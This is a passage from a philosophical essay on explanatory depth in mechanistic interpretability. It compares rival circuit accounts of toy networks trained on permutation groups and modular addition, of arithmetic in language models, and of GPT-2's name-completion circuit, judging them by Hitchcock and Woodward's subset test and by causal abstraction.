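Y = 3h, plus 2.5 if h is below 0.5 and b = 1

On this text, h and b are both 1, so Y is 3. Account A is Y = 3h, which leaves out the backup head, and Account B is the whole rule.

| h | b | Actual Y | Account A | Account B |
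|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Account A explains why Y is 3, because it correctly gives the effect of moderate changes to h. But B is deeper in two of the seven ways that Hitchcock and Woodward list. With the backup head intact, A holds only when h is at least 0.5, while B holds for every value of h. B therefore has the wider range for the same variable (the second way). B also includes a variable that A leaves in the background (the seventh way). B passes the subset test because it holds under every change that A holds under, and also under those that bring h below 0.5 while b is 1.

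Removing only the backup head makes Account A true for every value of h, so A is most reliable in a damaged network. Galileo's law, by contrast, fails when someone changes the planet.

Setting h to zero lowers Y only from 3 to 2.5, and removing the backup head changes nothing, but doing both lowers Y to 0. A researcher who ablated only one head at a time might wrongly conclude that the first head supplies a sixth of the score and the backup head is irrelevant. The result also depends on what value replaces h. If h averages 0.7 over other texts, replacing it with that average lowers Y to 2.1, as A implies, but replacing it with zero lowers Y only to 2.5, which refutes A.

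Ablating h to zero is a proper intervention even though it triggers the backup head, because the backup head comes on only because h has fallen and so lies on the path from h to Y. A would be right about a different explanandum, the part of the score that comes directly from the first head. Restricting A to values of h above 0.5 would also make it true, but it would not make A any deeper, as with the clause about the Planck length.

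Imbert's objection about irrelevant detail also applies here, since the backup head contributes nothing to the actual score. We can leave the backup head out if we only want to explain why Y is 3 rather than 2.1. It becomes relevant when we ask what Y would be without the first head, which is what researchers usually ask when they ablate a head.

### Compensation in real networks

Real language models behave somewhat like the toy case. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training and so might be expected to encourage backups.

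*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same effect for individual heads in models of various sizes and families. The compensation was imperfect, as in the toy case when Y falls to 2.5.

A single variable b would probably be too coarse for a real network. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines the effect of ablating three heads that copy a name to the output. Two later heads, which normally work against such copying, accounted for 39 percent of the compensation. Other backup heads contributed through a different mechanism. An account covering all of this would need several variables for the later heads and a rule for how each responds.

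### Causal abstraction

Researchers often want to explain a network's behaviour with an algorithm whose variables are not activations. The theory of causal abstraction defines when such an algorithm correctly describes a network. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task about two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. One algorithm checks whether the first pair matches (B1) and whether the second pair matches (B2), then answers "yes" if B1 and B2 agree.

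In a small network that Geiger and colleagues describe, two units compute max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1), where x1 and x2 represent the first two objects. Both units are zero exactly when the objects match, so together they can stand for B1. To test this, we can run the network on two matching pairs but patch in these units' values from a run in which the first two objects differ. In the algorithm, this makes B1 false and leaves B2 true, so the answer should change from "yes" to "no". The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree in this way under every corresponding intervention.

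In Hitchcock and Woodward's terms, the algorithm supplies g, the mapping locates the variables in the model, and the interventions under which the model and the algorithm agree belong to the range of invariance. Interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches that give the answer the algorithm implies, estimates how much of a chosen range the account covers.

Networks that learn a task from examples rarely have a separate set of neurons for each variable. In a network trained on the matching task, Geiger and others earlier found B1 and B2 only after rotating the activations, which means treating weighted sums of neurons as the variables. This mapping is still simple and linear. With more complicated mappings, researchers can find a step even in a system that does not carry it out separately.

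Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes B1 and the final answer but never computes B2. We can still recover B2, because the second pair match exactly when B1 and the final answer agree. But to change B1 without changing B2, we would have to overwrite B1 and replace the rule that produces the final answer. This is arguably not an intervention by Woodward's definition, which requires leaving intact the relations between the outcome and its other causes.

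### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on the mapping, causal abstraction rules out almost nothing. For any algorithm for a task and any network that performs the task, some mapping makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network. The proof assumes that the possible inputs form a list, even an infinite one, that no layer loses information about the input, that suitable activations in any layer could produce any output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Roughly, the activations contain enough information to identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can compute what the algorithm would do and set activations that produce the corresponding output.

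Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. Using flexible non-linear mappings, they matched an algorithm to small networks with random weights, and more than 80 percent of patches gave the expected answer. They also tested language models on naming the recipient in sentences where one person gives something to another. With non-linear mappings, they reached 100 percent on this measure even for models with random weights, which had learned nothing that an algorithm could describe. For a model with 410 million parameters, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

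This is a serious problem for ranking circuit accounts. If any mapping is allowed, every algorithm for the task will survive all of these patches, so the ranges will be equal and the subset test will not rank any account above another. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the mapping between a network and an algorithm is not unique, so even a single algorithm can correspond to several claims about where its variables are in the network.

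The problem resembles choosing a new value of the van der Waals constant a for every volume of gas, which would fit all the data but could not be used to answer what-if questions. A circuit account should therefore include its mapping, and researchers should fix the mapping before testing the account on new cases. Sutter and colleagues found that a learned mapping had low accuracy on sentences with names it had not been trained on.

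Geiger and colleagues reply that a strange mapping is not a defect if explanation is only about control, since we can use it to produce every change the algorithm describes. They therefore accept that the network implements the algorithm, but say that not every such claim explains much. People usually want to know how a network will behave on new inputs or after further training, and Geiger and colleagues expect a mapping that doesn't match how the network works to help little with this. They cite research in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict a model's behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

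This can be a way of applying the what-if standard to more changes, though it looks like a departure from it. The theorem covers only patches whose values come from running the network on some input, not activations halfway between two natural ones or changes to the weights. A mapping fitted to every detail of one set of weights would presumably fail after a little further training, whereas a simple account might still hold. If so, the simple account has a wider range of invariance in that respect, which gives Hitchcock and Woodward a reason to prefer it. New inputs alone may not separate the accounts, because the theorem guarantees a mapping that works for all of them, even if nobody could learn it from examples.

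### Scope and abstractness in explainable AI

Philosophers had already applied Woodward's account to machine learning, though mainly to relations between a system's inputs and outputs. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, criticize explanations that give only one alternative case. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan to someone who earns $32,000. Knowing that it would have approved the loan at $35,000 doesn't tell the applicant whether $34,000 would be enough with a different degree. White and d'Avila Garcez argue that an explanation also needs an equation relating the decision to its causes. The same criticism applies to reporting a single ablation without saying how the score depends on the head.

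Buijsman (2022), in *Defining Explanation and Explanatory Depth in XAI*, also requires a generalization. Buijsman builds on Hitchcock and Woodward's account of depth, but counts an explanation as deeper if it applies to more algorithms or if it uses more abstract variables that remain specific to the case.

One image classifier recognizes a fish called the tench by the fingers in the picture, because anglers tend to hold the fish up for the camera. We can explain this by saying that fingers and tench were strongly correlated in the training data, so relying on fingers was the easiest way to improve accuracy. Buijsman thinks this explanation is better partly because it is broad enough to also cover hiring software that learned to reject women. Hitchcock and Woodward would call this breadth "scope" and deny that it adds depth, as they do for the neural circuit that snails share with humans.

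However, Buijsman also gives a reason they could accept, which is that the explanation shows how the classifier would change if its training data were different. We can say this without mentioning any other system. Let X be the proportion of tench photographs that show fingers, and let Y be how much the classifier relies on fingers. Retraining the classifier on other photographs is then an intervention on X, and an explanation that includes X is deeper than one that leaves the training data in the background. The hiring software is only evidence that the relation is robust.

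Buijsman's example of abstractness is a picture of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel, which a classifier labelled "banana". Saying that the picture is mostly yellow seems to explain the label better than listing the colours of particular pixels, provided that other mostly yellow pictures get the same label. Woodward's idea of conditional irrelevance provides a way to test this condition, which also works inside a network. If "male" is an adequate summary of the activation at "king", then replacing that activation with the one at "prince" should leave the difference between the scores for "he" and "she" almost unchanged. If the difference changes a lot, the account needs a finer variable than gender.

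## Rival accounts of small networks trained on group operations

The clearest dispute between circuit accounts concerns combining permutations, a simpler task than choosing pronouns. Two teams trained small networks of the same design on this task and reached different conclusions about how the networks do it. A third team then tried to reconcile the two accounts.

### Combining permutations

A permutation is a way of rearranging things. Suppose five objects stand in a row, A B C D E. One permutation swaps the first and last objects, which gives E B C D A. Another moves the last object to the front and the others one place to the right, which turns E B C D A into A E B C D. The product of the two is the single permutation that has the same effect as doing the first and then the second, so it takes A B C D E to A E B C D. Doing them in the opposite order gives D A B C E.

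The 120 permutations of five objects form a group, which means roughly that combining any two gives another, and that each can be undone. The network receives two of them, p and then q, as arbitrary labels, with no information about what they do to a row of objects. Each neuron adds a number that depends on p to a number that depends on q, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

output = max(0, L(p) + R(q))

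The network then scores each of the 120 possible products with a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. After training on some of the 14,400 pairs, it gets nearly all the others right too.

### Matrices or cosets

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network multiplies matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices of two permutations gives the matrix of their product. The main one here, the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices. A simpler one, the sign, assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest.

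On this account, the network looks up the matrices of p and q, multiplies them, and compares the result with the matrix of each candidate answer. The score is a trace, the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and it is highest when the candidate is the product. For the standard representation, the trace is one less than the number of objects the candidate puts in the right place. In our example, A E B C D has all five objects in the right place and scores 4, while E A B C D has three and scores 2.

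In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, the traces for the standard representation and the sign accounted for 84.8 percent of the variation in the scores. The network's loss is lower the more probability it gives to right answers. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that corresponds to the product's standard matrix raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, above the 4.79 that random guessing would give. Replacing the neurons' outputs with the matrix entries lowered the loss by 70 percent.

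Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign. The 24 permutations that leave the fifth object in place form a subgroup, since combining any two of them also leaves it in place. Combining each of them with one further permutation gives a coset, such as the 24 permutations that move the fifth object to first place. On this account, the neurons test which cosets the product belongs to.

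One of their example neurons tests whether the product moves the fifth object to first place. Its two numbers depend on where the object would be after p:

| Place k | L(p) if p moves the fifth object to place k | R(q) if q moves the object in place k to first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

If the product passes the test, the two numbers cancel and the neuron outputs 0, so any other output means the product has failed. But a product that fails can also give 0. In our example, both numbers are −4, so the neuron outputs 0 although E ends up in second place. A second neuron with all the signs reversed outputs 8, which reveals the failure. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of places, are enough to identify any permutation.

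Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on this group and found that nearly every neuron's numbers were almost constant within the cosets of some subgroup. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the networks. Neurons that tested for the same coset had similar effects on the scores, with an average correlation of 0.81. The correlation was about zero for neurons that tested for cosets of different but related subgroups, although the matrix account often classes such neurons together.

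The two accounts are hard to tell apart from the scores alone. Counting how many of the 25 cosets contain both the product and a candidate gives the number of objects the candidate puts in the right place, which is the trace plus one. Like the two models of Ann and Ben, the accounts can fit the same outputs but differ on what happens when someone intervenes inside the system.

### Interventions that don't separate the accounts

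Stander and colleagues therefore ran several interventions on the neurons. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later ran the same interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53, which means adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 53. Because 53 is prime, the group's only subgroups are the whole group and the one containing just 0, so the coset account can't be right for these networks.

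| Change | Accuracy, permutations | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the lookup tables for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both L and R | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of only one | 0% | 0% |
| Replace max(0, s) with the absolute value of s | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging 1 | 88% | 49.8% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.2% |

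Every change had the same kind of effect in both groups. Most of the changes are testing interventions, since they alter how well the network performs, and the coset account correctly implies the results for permutations. But something other than cosets produces the same results for addition, so these results are weak evidence for the coset account.

Stander and colleagues gave special weight to the absolute-value intervention, because it reduced the loss to less than a millionth of its former value and the matrix account gives no reason to expect this. Wu and colleagues explain the result without mentioning cosets. Since max(0, s) is half of s plus half of its absolute value, and the half-s terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons, replacing max(0, s) with the absolute value of s roughly doubles the useful signal. The matrix account implies nothing about the result of this intervention,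 because it doesn't specify how the neurons multiply.

The coset account does better at explaining the evidence for its rival. Chughtai and colleagues divided the variation in the outputs of the neurons that use the standard representation into four parts. One input's matrix accounted for 39.6 percent, the other's for 37.1 percent and the product's for only 11.3 percent. They suspected that the remaining 12.1 percent was a by-product of using such simple neurons to multiply. The same calculation for the example neuron in the table above gives 38.8, 38.8, 11.8 and 10.6 percent.

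The match is striking because the example was meant only to illustrate how such neurons work. The example neuron's average output over all pairs with the same product is 0 if the product moves the fifth object to first place and 2 if it doesn't. This average is the part of the output that looks like the product's matrix. The coset account therefore also implies that removing that part will make the network fail.

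### A joint account

Wu and colleagues found more structure in the same kind of network. The matrices of the standard representation act on points in four-dimensional space, and five evenly spaced points merely change places with one another when any of these matrices acts on them. The network has at least one neuron for each of the 25 pairs of these points. In terms of our example, each place in the row has a fixed number, say 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron that tests whether the product moves the object in place i to place j outputs

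max(0, number of place m − number of place k)

where p moves the object in place i to place k, and q moves the object in place m to place j. If k and m are the same place, the product passes the test and the output is 0. For i = 5 and j = 1, this is exactly the neuron in the table.

The account also specifies how the neurons combine. With a suitable choice of scale,

score of a candidate = 8 − total output of the five neurons that test for the candidate's five moves

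The right answer passes all five tests and scores 8. In our example, E A B C D scores 0 and A E C B D scores 6, although each differs from the right answer by one swap. The matrix account gives these two wrong answers the same score because each puts three objects in the right place. The traces left about 15 percent of the variation in Chughtai and colleagues' scores unexplained, so their network's scores could include differences of this kind. However, removing that 15 percent did not make the network perform worse.

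Wu and colleagues proved that the numbers a neuron assigns to one input fit their joint account if and only if those numbers belong to a single representation, as Chughtai's team had observed, and are constant on cosets, as Stander's team had observed. They add a description of how the parts of a neuron fit together and how the computation is divided among neurons.

This also explains why, as Chughtai's team had noticed, networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one with matrices of the same size. The standard representation needs only five points, and so 25 neurons, whereas the other needs at least ten points and 100 neurons.

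### Proving accuracy from an explanation

Wu and colleagues tested their account by using it to prove how accurate a network must be. They built an idealized network that follows the account exactly and calculated its lead, the amount by which its score for the right answer exceeds the next-highest score. The lead is the same for every input pair, so one run of the idealized network is enough to find it. They then used the differences between the real and idealized networks' weights to calculate how far apart the two networks' scores for a pair could be. If the lead is larger than this possible error, the real network must get that pair right.

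They trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. The proof guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. Checking a network with the proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. A similar proof based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network.

The comparison is less decisive than these figures suggest. Where the coset account left details unspecified, the proof had to assume the worst case, and Wu and colleagues say that a failed proof is not strong evidence against an account. High accuracy alone does not support an explanation either, because testing every pair of inputs can establish accuracy without one. But a successful proof shows that the network's weights are close to the idealized ones. The account then holds, to within a known error, for every change of input. The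 proof does not cover interventions on the neurons, though two networks with nearly the same weights should respond similarly to many such interventions.

### Applying the subset test

We can now write the three accounts as generalizations:

| Account | Variables | Generalization | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix | Matrices of the inputs and their product | Each score is a sum of traces | How a neuron's output depends on the inputs |
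| Coset | For each neuron, the cosets the inputs belong to | The two numbers cancel only if the product is in the neuron's coset | The exact scores |
| Joint | Where each input moves each object, and the number of each place | The two formulas above | Why some networks don't fit |

The subset test does not rank the matrix account against the coset account. Only the matrix account gives a score for every candidate when an input changes, but it has no variable for a single neuron, so only the coset account covers a change to one. For example, if someone removes the neuron that tests for a move from fifth place to first, the coset account implies that candidates making this move will score higher relative to the others, because the neuron had been counting against them.

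The joint account implies that these candidates' scores rise by exactly the neuron's output. In a network that fits the joint account, it holds under the changes the coset account covers and also gives the scores, so it passes the subset test. It seems to pass against the matrix account too, if we ask only which candidate wins. If we ask for exact scores, the joint and matrix accounts conflict, and we would have to measure the network to find out which is closer.

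This verdict applies only to some networks. In 45 percent of the 100 networks, Wu and colleagues found either that the places' numbers differed from neuron to neuron or that some of the 25 pairs had no neuron. For the group of even permutations of five objects, 78 percent of networks had one of these faults. The joint account is false of such networks, however well it explains others. The two earlier observations about single neurons held in every network Wu and colleagues examined on permutations of five objects.

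### Modular addition and later work

Researchers have studied addition modulo n even more than permutations. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe two earlier accounts of how networks perform it, the clock and the pizza. In both, the network places the numbers around a circle. In the clock account, it adds the two angles, which amounts to multiplying two rotation matrices. In the pizza account, it averages the two points.

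Addition modulo 12 shows the difference. Both 3 + 3 and 0 + 6 make 6, so in the clock account the network reaches the same point for both. In the pizza account, the average of 3 and 3 lies on the edge of the circle, while the average of 0 and 6 lies at the centre. The two accounts therefore differ on what would change inside the network if the input changed from 3 + 3 to 0 + 6.

McCracken and colleagues use the idea of an approximate coset to describe both in the same way. When n is 66, a neuron may respond in the same way to all numbers that leave the same remainder after division by 6, and these numbers form an exact coset. When n is 67, which is prime, the neuron's response fades gradually as numbers get further apart on a suitably reordered circle. Each neuron narrows the answer to an exact or approximate coset, and several of these together identify it. In many networks of different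 designs, replacing neurons with simple waves that have this property did not reduce accuracy.

This description applies more widely than the clock or the pizza, but for any one network it can be used to answer fewer what-if questions, because it doesn't specify whether the network adds angles or averages points. So on Hitchcock and Woodward's account, it is not deeper than whichever of the two is right about that network. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that networks use exact or approximate cosets for every group, but did not test groups between the extremes of addition and permutations.

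Work in 2026 has drawn on both representations and cosets. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that for any finite group, an idealized form of training almost always leads each neuron to settle on a single representation. Each neuron's three sets of numbers also become aligned, much as Wu's team had observed. The proof covers neurons that square their input instead of using max(0, s), and it fully describes how the neurons combine only for groups where order doesn't matter.

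*Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026) studies a network that tracks a running product of even permutations. The network's later outputs agreed at least 99.5 percent of the time when two internal states belonged to the same coset, and at most 1.2 percent of the time when they belonged to different cosets. Interventions could also transfer a coset from one state to another. The paper explains the geometry of these states with a four-dimensional representation.

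Results about training answer a different question from the one the first two teams disagreed about. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not produce waves just because a network can use them to add. Explaining why training does produce them requires variables such as the training data, which accounts of a finished network treat as background conditions.

### Many accounts of one small network

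The researchers who studied permutations compared only a few accounts. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many accounts a systematic search would find that pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One can compute this as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

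They first tried every possible circuit and kept the 85 that still gave the right answers when they removed the rest of the network. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as "and", that matched its activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all. Finally, they started from two algorithms and searched for neurons that could stand for their variables. Of the mappings they found, 159 gave the right result under every patch, including some for each algorithm.

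The problem was worse in larger networks. As the number of neurons per layer increased from two to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the numbers but did not eliminate the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that passed.

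Many of these ties may arise because the tests are weak. Each of the 85 circuits was tested under only one drastic change, the removal of the rest of the network. Some might fail if only part of the rest were removed, because what remained could interfere. Partial removals could therefore show that one circuit claim has a wider range than another. The 45,543 readings had to fit only the activations that the network normally produces. A barometer likewise tracks the weather without causing it, so intervening on the activations by patching might well eliminate many of these readings.

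The 159 mappings are harder to separate because they have already passed the patching test. Some may not be rivals, since two layers can carry the same information. But when the mappings belong to different algorithms, their ranges consist of interventions on different variables. Neither range contains the other, so the subset test cannot rank them. Preferring the simplest account doesn't settle the matter either, as Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments. They suggest that researchers could accept several explanations if each is good enough for prediction and control.

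Hitchcock and Woodward could accept this too, since their account allows a fact to have more than one explanation. But they would have reason to prefer an account that included the variables of both algorithms and correctly implied what happens when someone patches one variable from each together. Such an account would pass the subset test against both. Wu and colleagues arrived at their joint account in a similar way, by examining which combinations of matrix entries each neuron used, a question Chughtai's team had left open.

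## Rival accounts of addition and name completion in language models

Researchers can test a network trained only to combine permutations on every possible input. They cannot do this for a language model, which accepts any text, but they can test it on every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, since there are only 10,000. Three teams have described in quite different terms how language models do these sums, and we can compare their accounts using one example, 36 + 59.

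### One sum, three accounts

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that models add with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules, each in a single neuron. Some neurons respond to a property of the total and raise the score of every number that has it. For 36 + 59, one neuron might favour numbers in the nineties, another numbers ending in 5, and a third multiples of 5. If each added one point (an invented figure), 95 would score 3, 85 and 90 would score 2, and 93 would score 1. The correct answer would then have the highest score, although no neuron favours it alone. Without the neuron for the nineties, 95 would tie with 85 and every other number that ends in 5.

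Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something closer to a single method. On their account, a model represents each number by its place on a line and on four circles, an arrangement they call a helix. The circles have 2, 5, 10 and 100 places, so numbers with the same last digit share a place on the circle of 10. The model adds two numbers by rotation, which sums their angles on each circle. For 36 + 59, the angles on the circle of 10 are 216° and 324°. They sum to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the place for numbers ending in 5. On the circle of 100, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which sum to 342°, the place for 95. Neighbouring numbers are 3.6° apart on the circle of 100 and 36° apart on the circle of 10, so 95 is easier to tell from 94 on the circle of 10. The line distinguishes 95 from 195, which has the same place on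 every circle.

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model rotates by means of a formula such as

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

For the circle of 10, this gives (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59), or about −1, which is the cosine of 180°. They could not find where the network does this calculation.

The third account comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, who studied the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They used a simplified stand-in for the model, with 30 million artificial neurons, called features, that are easier to interpret than the real ones. They traced how the features affect one another, then tested the result by changing the corresponding activity in the original model. For 36 + 59 they found two paths. One adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gives a total near 92. The other uses only the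 last digits, 6 and 9, and gives a last digit of 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But their trace of that conversation showed the same features as before. The schoolbook method is a fourth account, which gives the right total for every sum but apparently misdescribes what happens inside the model. Like the reduced form for Ann and Ben, it would probably fail if someone intervened on the intermediate steps.

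### What the percentages measure

| | Nikankin and colleagues | Kantamneni and Tegmark | Lindsey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-J | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Other models | Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J | Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | None |
| Numbers added | 0 to 300 | 0 to 99 | 0 to 99 |
| Main interventions | Patch or remove heads and neurons | Patch in the helix's version of an activation | Suppress or swap features |
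| Share recovered | 97% of a score for the right answer | 86% of the effect of an ordinary patch | No overall figure |

These figures do not show that the first account is the most accurate, because each account explains something different. To get 97 percent, Nikankin and colleagues kept six attention heads and all the neurons, and replaced the outputs of the other heads with averages. They then divided the right answer's score by the highest score of any answer. If the right answer scores 19 and a wrong one 20, this ratio is 0.95, although the model gets the sum wrong. The 97 percent figure is also little evidence about the heuristics, since it would be the same whatever the neurons were doing.

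Their other experiments tested the heuristics more directly. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 percent, were enough to keep the score high, and 91 percent of these neurons fitted one of the rules on the researchers' list. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. The account implies this pattern, because several rules support each answer and the others remain when one is removed.

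Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with a different first number and then patched in the original number's activation, which raised the score of the original answer by 8.34 points. Patching in the helix's approximation of that activation raised it by 7.21, and using a polynomial with as many terms as the helix raised it by 3.09. The helix still did well when they fitted it to 80 percent of the numbers and tested it on the rest, so its success does not come merely from being fitted to the numbers it was tested on. They also wrote formulas based on the line and circles for about 1 percent of the model's neurons. With all other neurons set to their averages, these formulas gave about 75 percent of the performance obtained with the neurons' real values.

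Both teams tested their patches on problems that the models get right, which restricts the range more than it may seem. GPT-J gets 80.5 percent of Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums right, but only 23 percent of Nikankin and colleagues'. Nikankin and colleagues used larger numbers and a bare prompt such as "36+59=", whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark began the prompt with an instruction to output only a number. Two accounts of the same model may therefore explain its behaviour under rather different background conditions.

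### Whether the accounts compete

The helix and the heuristics are largely compatible, although *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) presents them as opposing answers to whether language models calculate or match patterns. Suppose a neuron computes the cosine of the angle between the total and 5 on the circle of 10, and responds only when the cosine is above 0.9. The cosine is 1 for totals ending in 5 and 0.81 for totals ending in 4 or 6, so the neuron responds only to totals ending in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would correctly classify it as a heuristic, and Kantamneni and Tegmark would correctly classify it as reading the helix.

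To this extent the accounts explain different things. The helix explains how the answer changes when the representation of 36 changes, while the heuristics explain how it changes when certain neurons are removed. Neither range of changes contains the other, so the subset test does not rank the two accounts. An account that gave both the helix and the rule each neuron uses to read it would pass the test against either, as Wu and colleagues' joint account did for permutations. The description of two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku looks like a rough version of such an account, although it concerns a different model.

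The remaining disagreement is about whether the model computes the answer in ordered steps. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, the middle layers first build a helix for the total, and the later layers read the answer from it. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of separate rules. If Kantamneni and Tegmark are right, then when the model adds 36 and 59, replacing the helix for 95 with the one for 96 should make all the later neurons favour 96. If each neuron instead computes its property directly from 36 and 59, many would still favour 95.

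In GPT-J, the evidence favours a helix for the total. At some layers, patching in a nine-term helix fitted to the total restored the right answer better than a standard 27-term summary of the activations. The effect was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model probably uses a modified method. Since Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly on Llama 3 8B, each team may be right about its own main model. In that case, the disagreement would be about scope, and neither account would be deeper than the other.

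GPT-J's mistakes do not settle the matter either. Of its wrong numerical answers, 46 percent are ten too low and 28 percent are ten too high. A failure to carry would explain answers that are ten too low, but these were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. All three accounts allow for a correct last digit with the wrong tens. In the two-path account, for example, an estimate of 89 instead of 92 would make 85 the nearest number ending in 5.

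### Larger numbers and other wordings

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J represents numbers from 100 up differently from smaller ones, so the helix they describe may not extend past 99. The schoolbook method looks less wrong for much longer numbers. *Close enough?* (2026) reports that errors in sums of about ten digits tend to be off by one, because noise pushes a signal for carrying across the boundary between two digits. An account of small sums without a variable for carrying would not explain these errors.

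How well the helix works also depends on the operation. It recovers about 95 percent of the effect of an ordinary patch when GPT-J subtracts 23 from a number, but only 66 percent when GPT-J multiplies a number by 1.5. Training is another background condition. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models trained from scratch on addition develop circles if they read long numbers in several pieces. If they read each number as one piece, circles appear only under some training procedures.

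The heuristic account of arithmetic has held up better under changes of wording than one might expect. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as symbols, Python code and stories. They found a small set of heuristic neurons that matter in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction.

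This is good evidence that the same neurons deliver the answer in each format, but weaker evidence about why the model failed, because the patch copies activations from layers where the answer is already starting to form. The cause could lie earlier, in how the model finds the numbers to add. Naganna and colleagues cite a study of the attention heads that bring the two numbers together, in which the set of heads that sufficed for simple prompts failed on stories and code. So the account of the neurons may hold in formats where an account of those heads does not.

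Lindsey and colleagues found an even wider range of contexts for one part of their account. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. Replacing this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the model's answer to 1998, as the account implies. Similarly, Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. Using circles to represent the numbers, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14 and converts 14 back into a month, February.

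These are changes in background conditions, and the accounts of the adding step still hold under them. But Lindsey and colleagues chose their examples from the cases where their method worked, and they say it gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

### How GPT-2 completes a name

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, completes such sentences. They proposed that it uses a simple algorithm:

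1. Find all the names in the sentence: Mary, John, John.
2. Remove every name that occurs more than once, here John.
3. Output the name that remains.

Their circuit has 26 heads of seven kinds, three of which carry out the main steps. Duplicate-token heads detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before. Inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from John. Name-mover heads then attend to Mary and copy that name to the output. The other four kinds help detect the repetition, counteract the copying, or serve as backups when the main name-movers are missing.

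The explanandum is Mary's score minus John's, which averages 3.56. The model scores the right name above the other name 99.3 percent of the time, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the right name scores highest among all words 79.7 percent of the time. The circuit was meant to explain why the model scores Mary above John, not why it scores Mary above "the" or "him".

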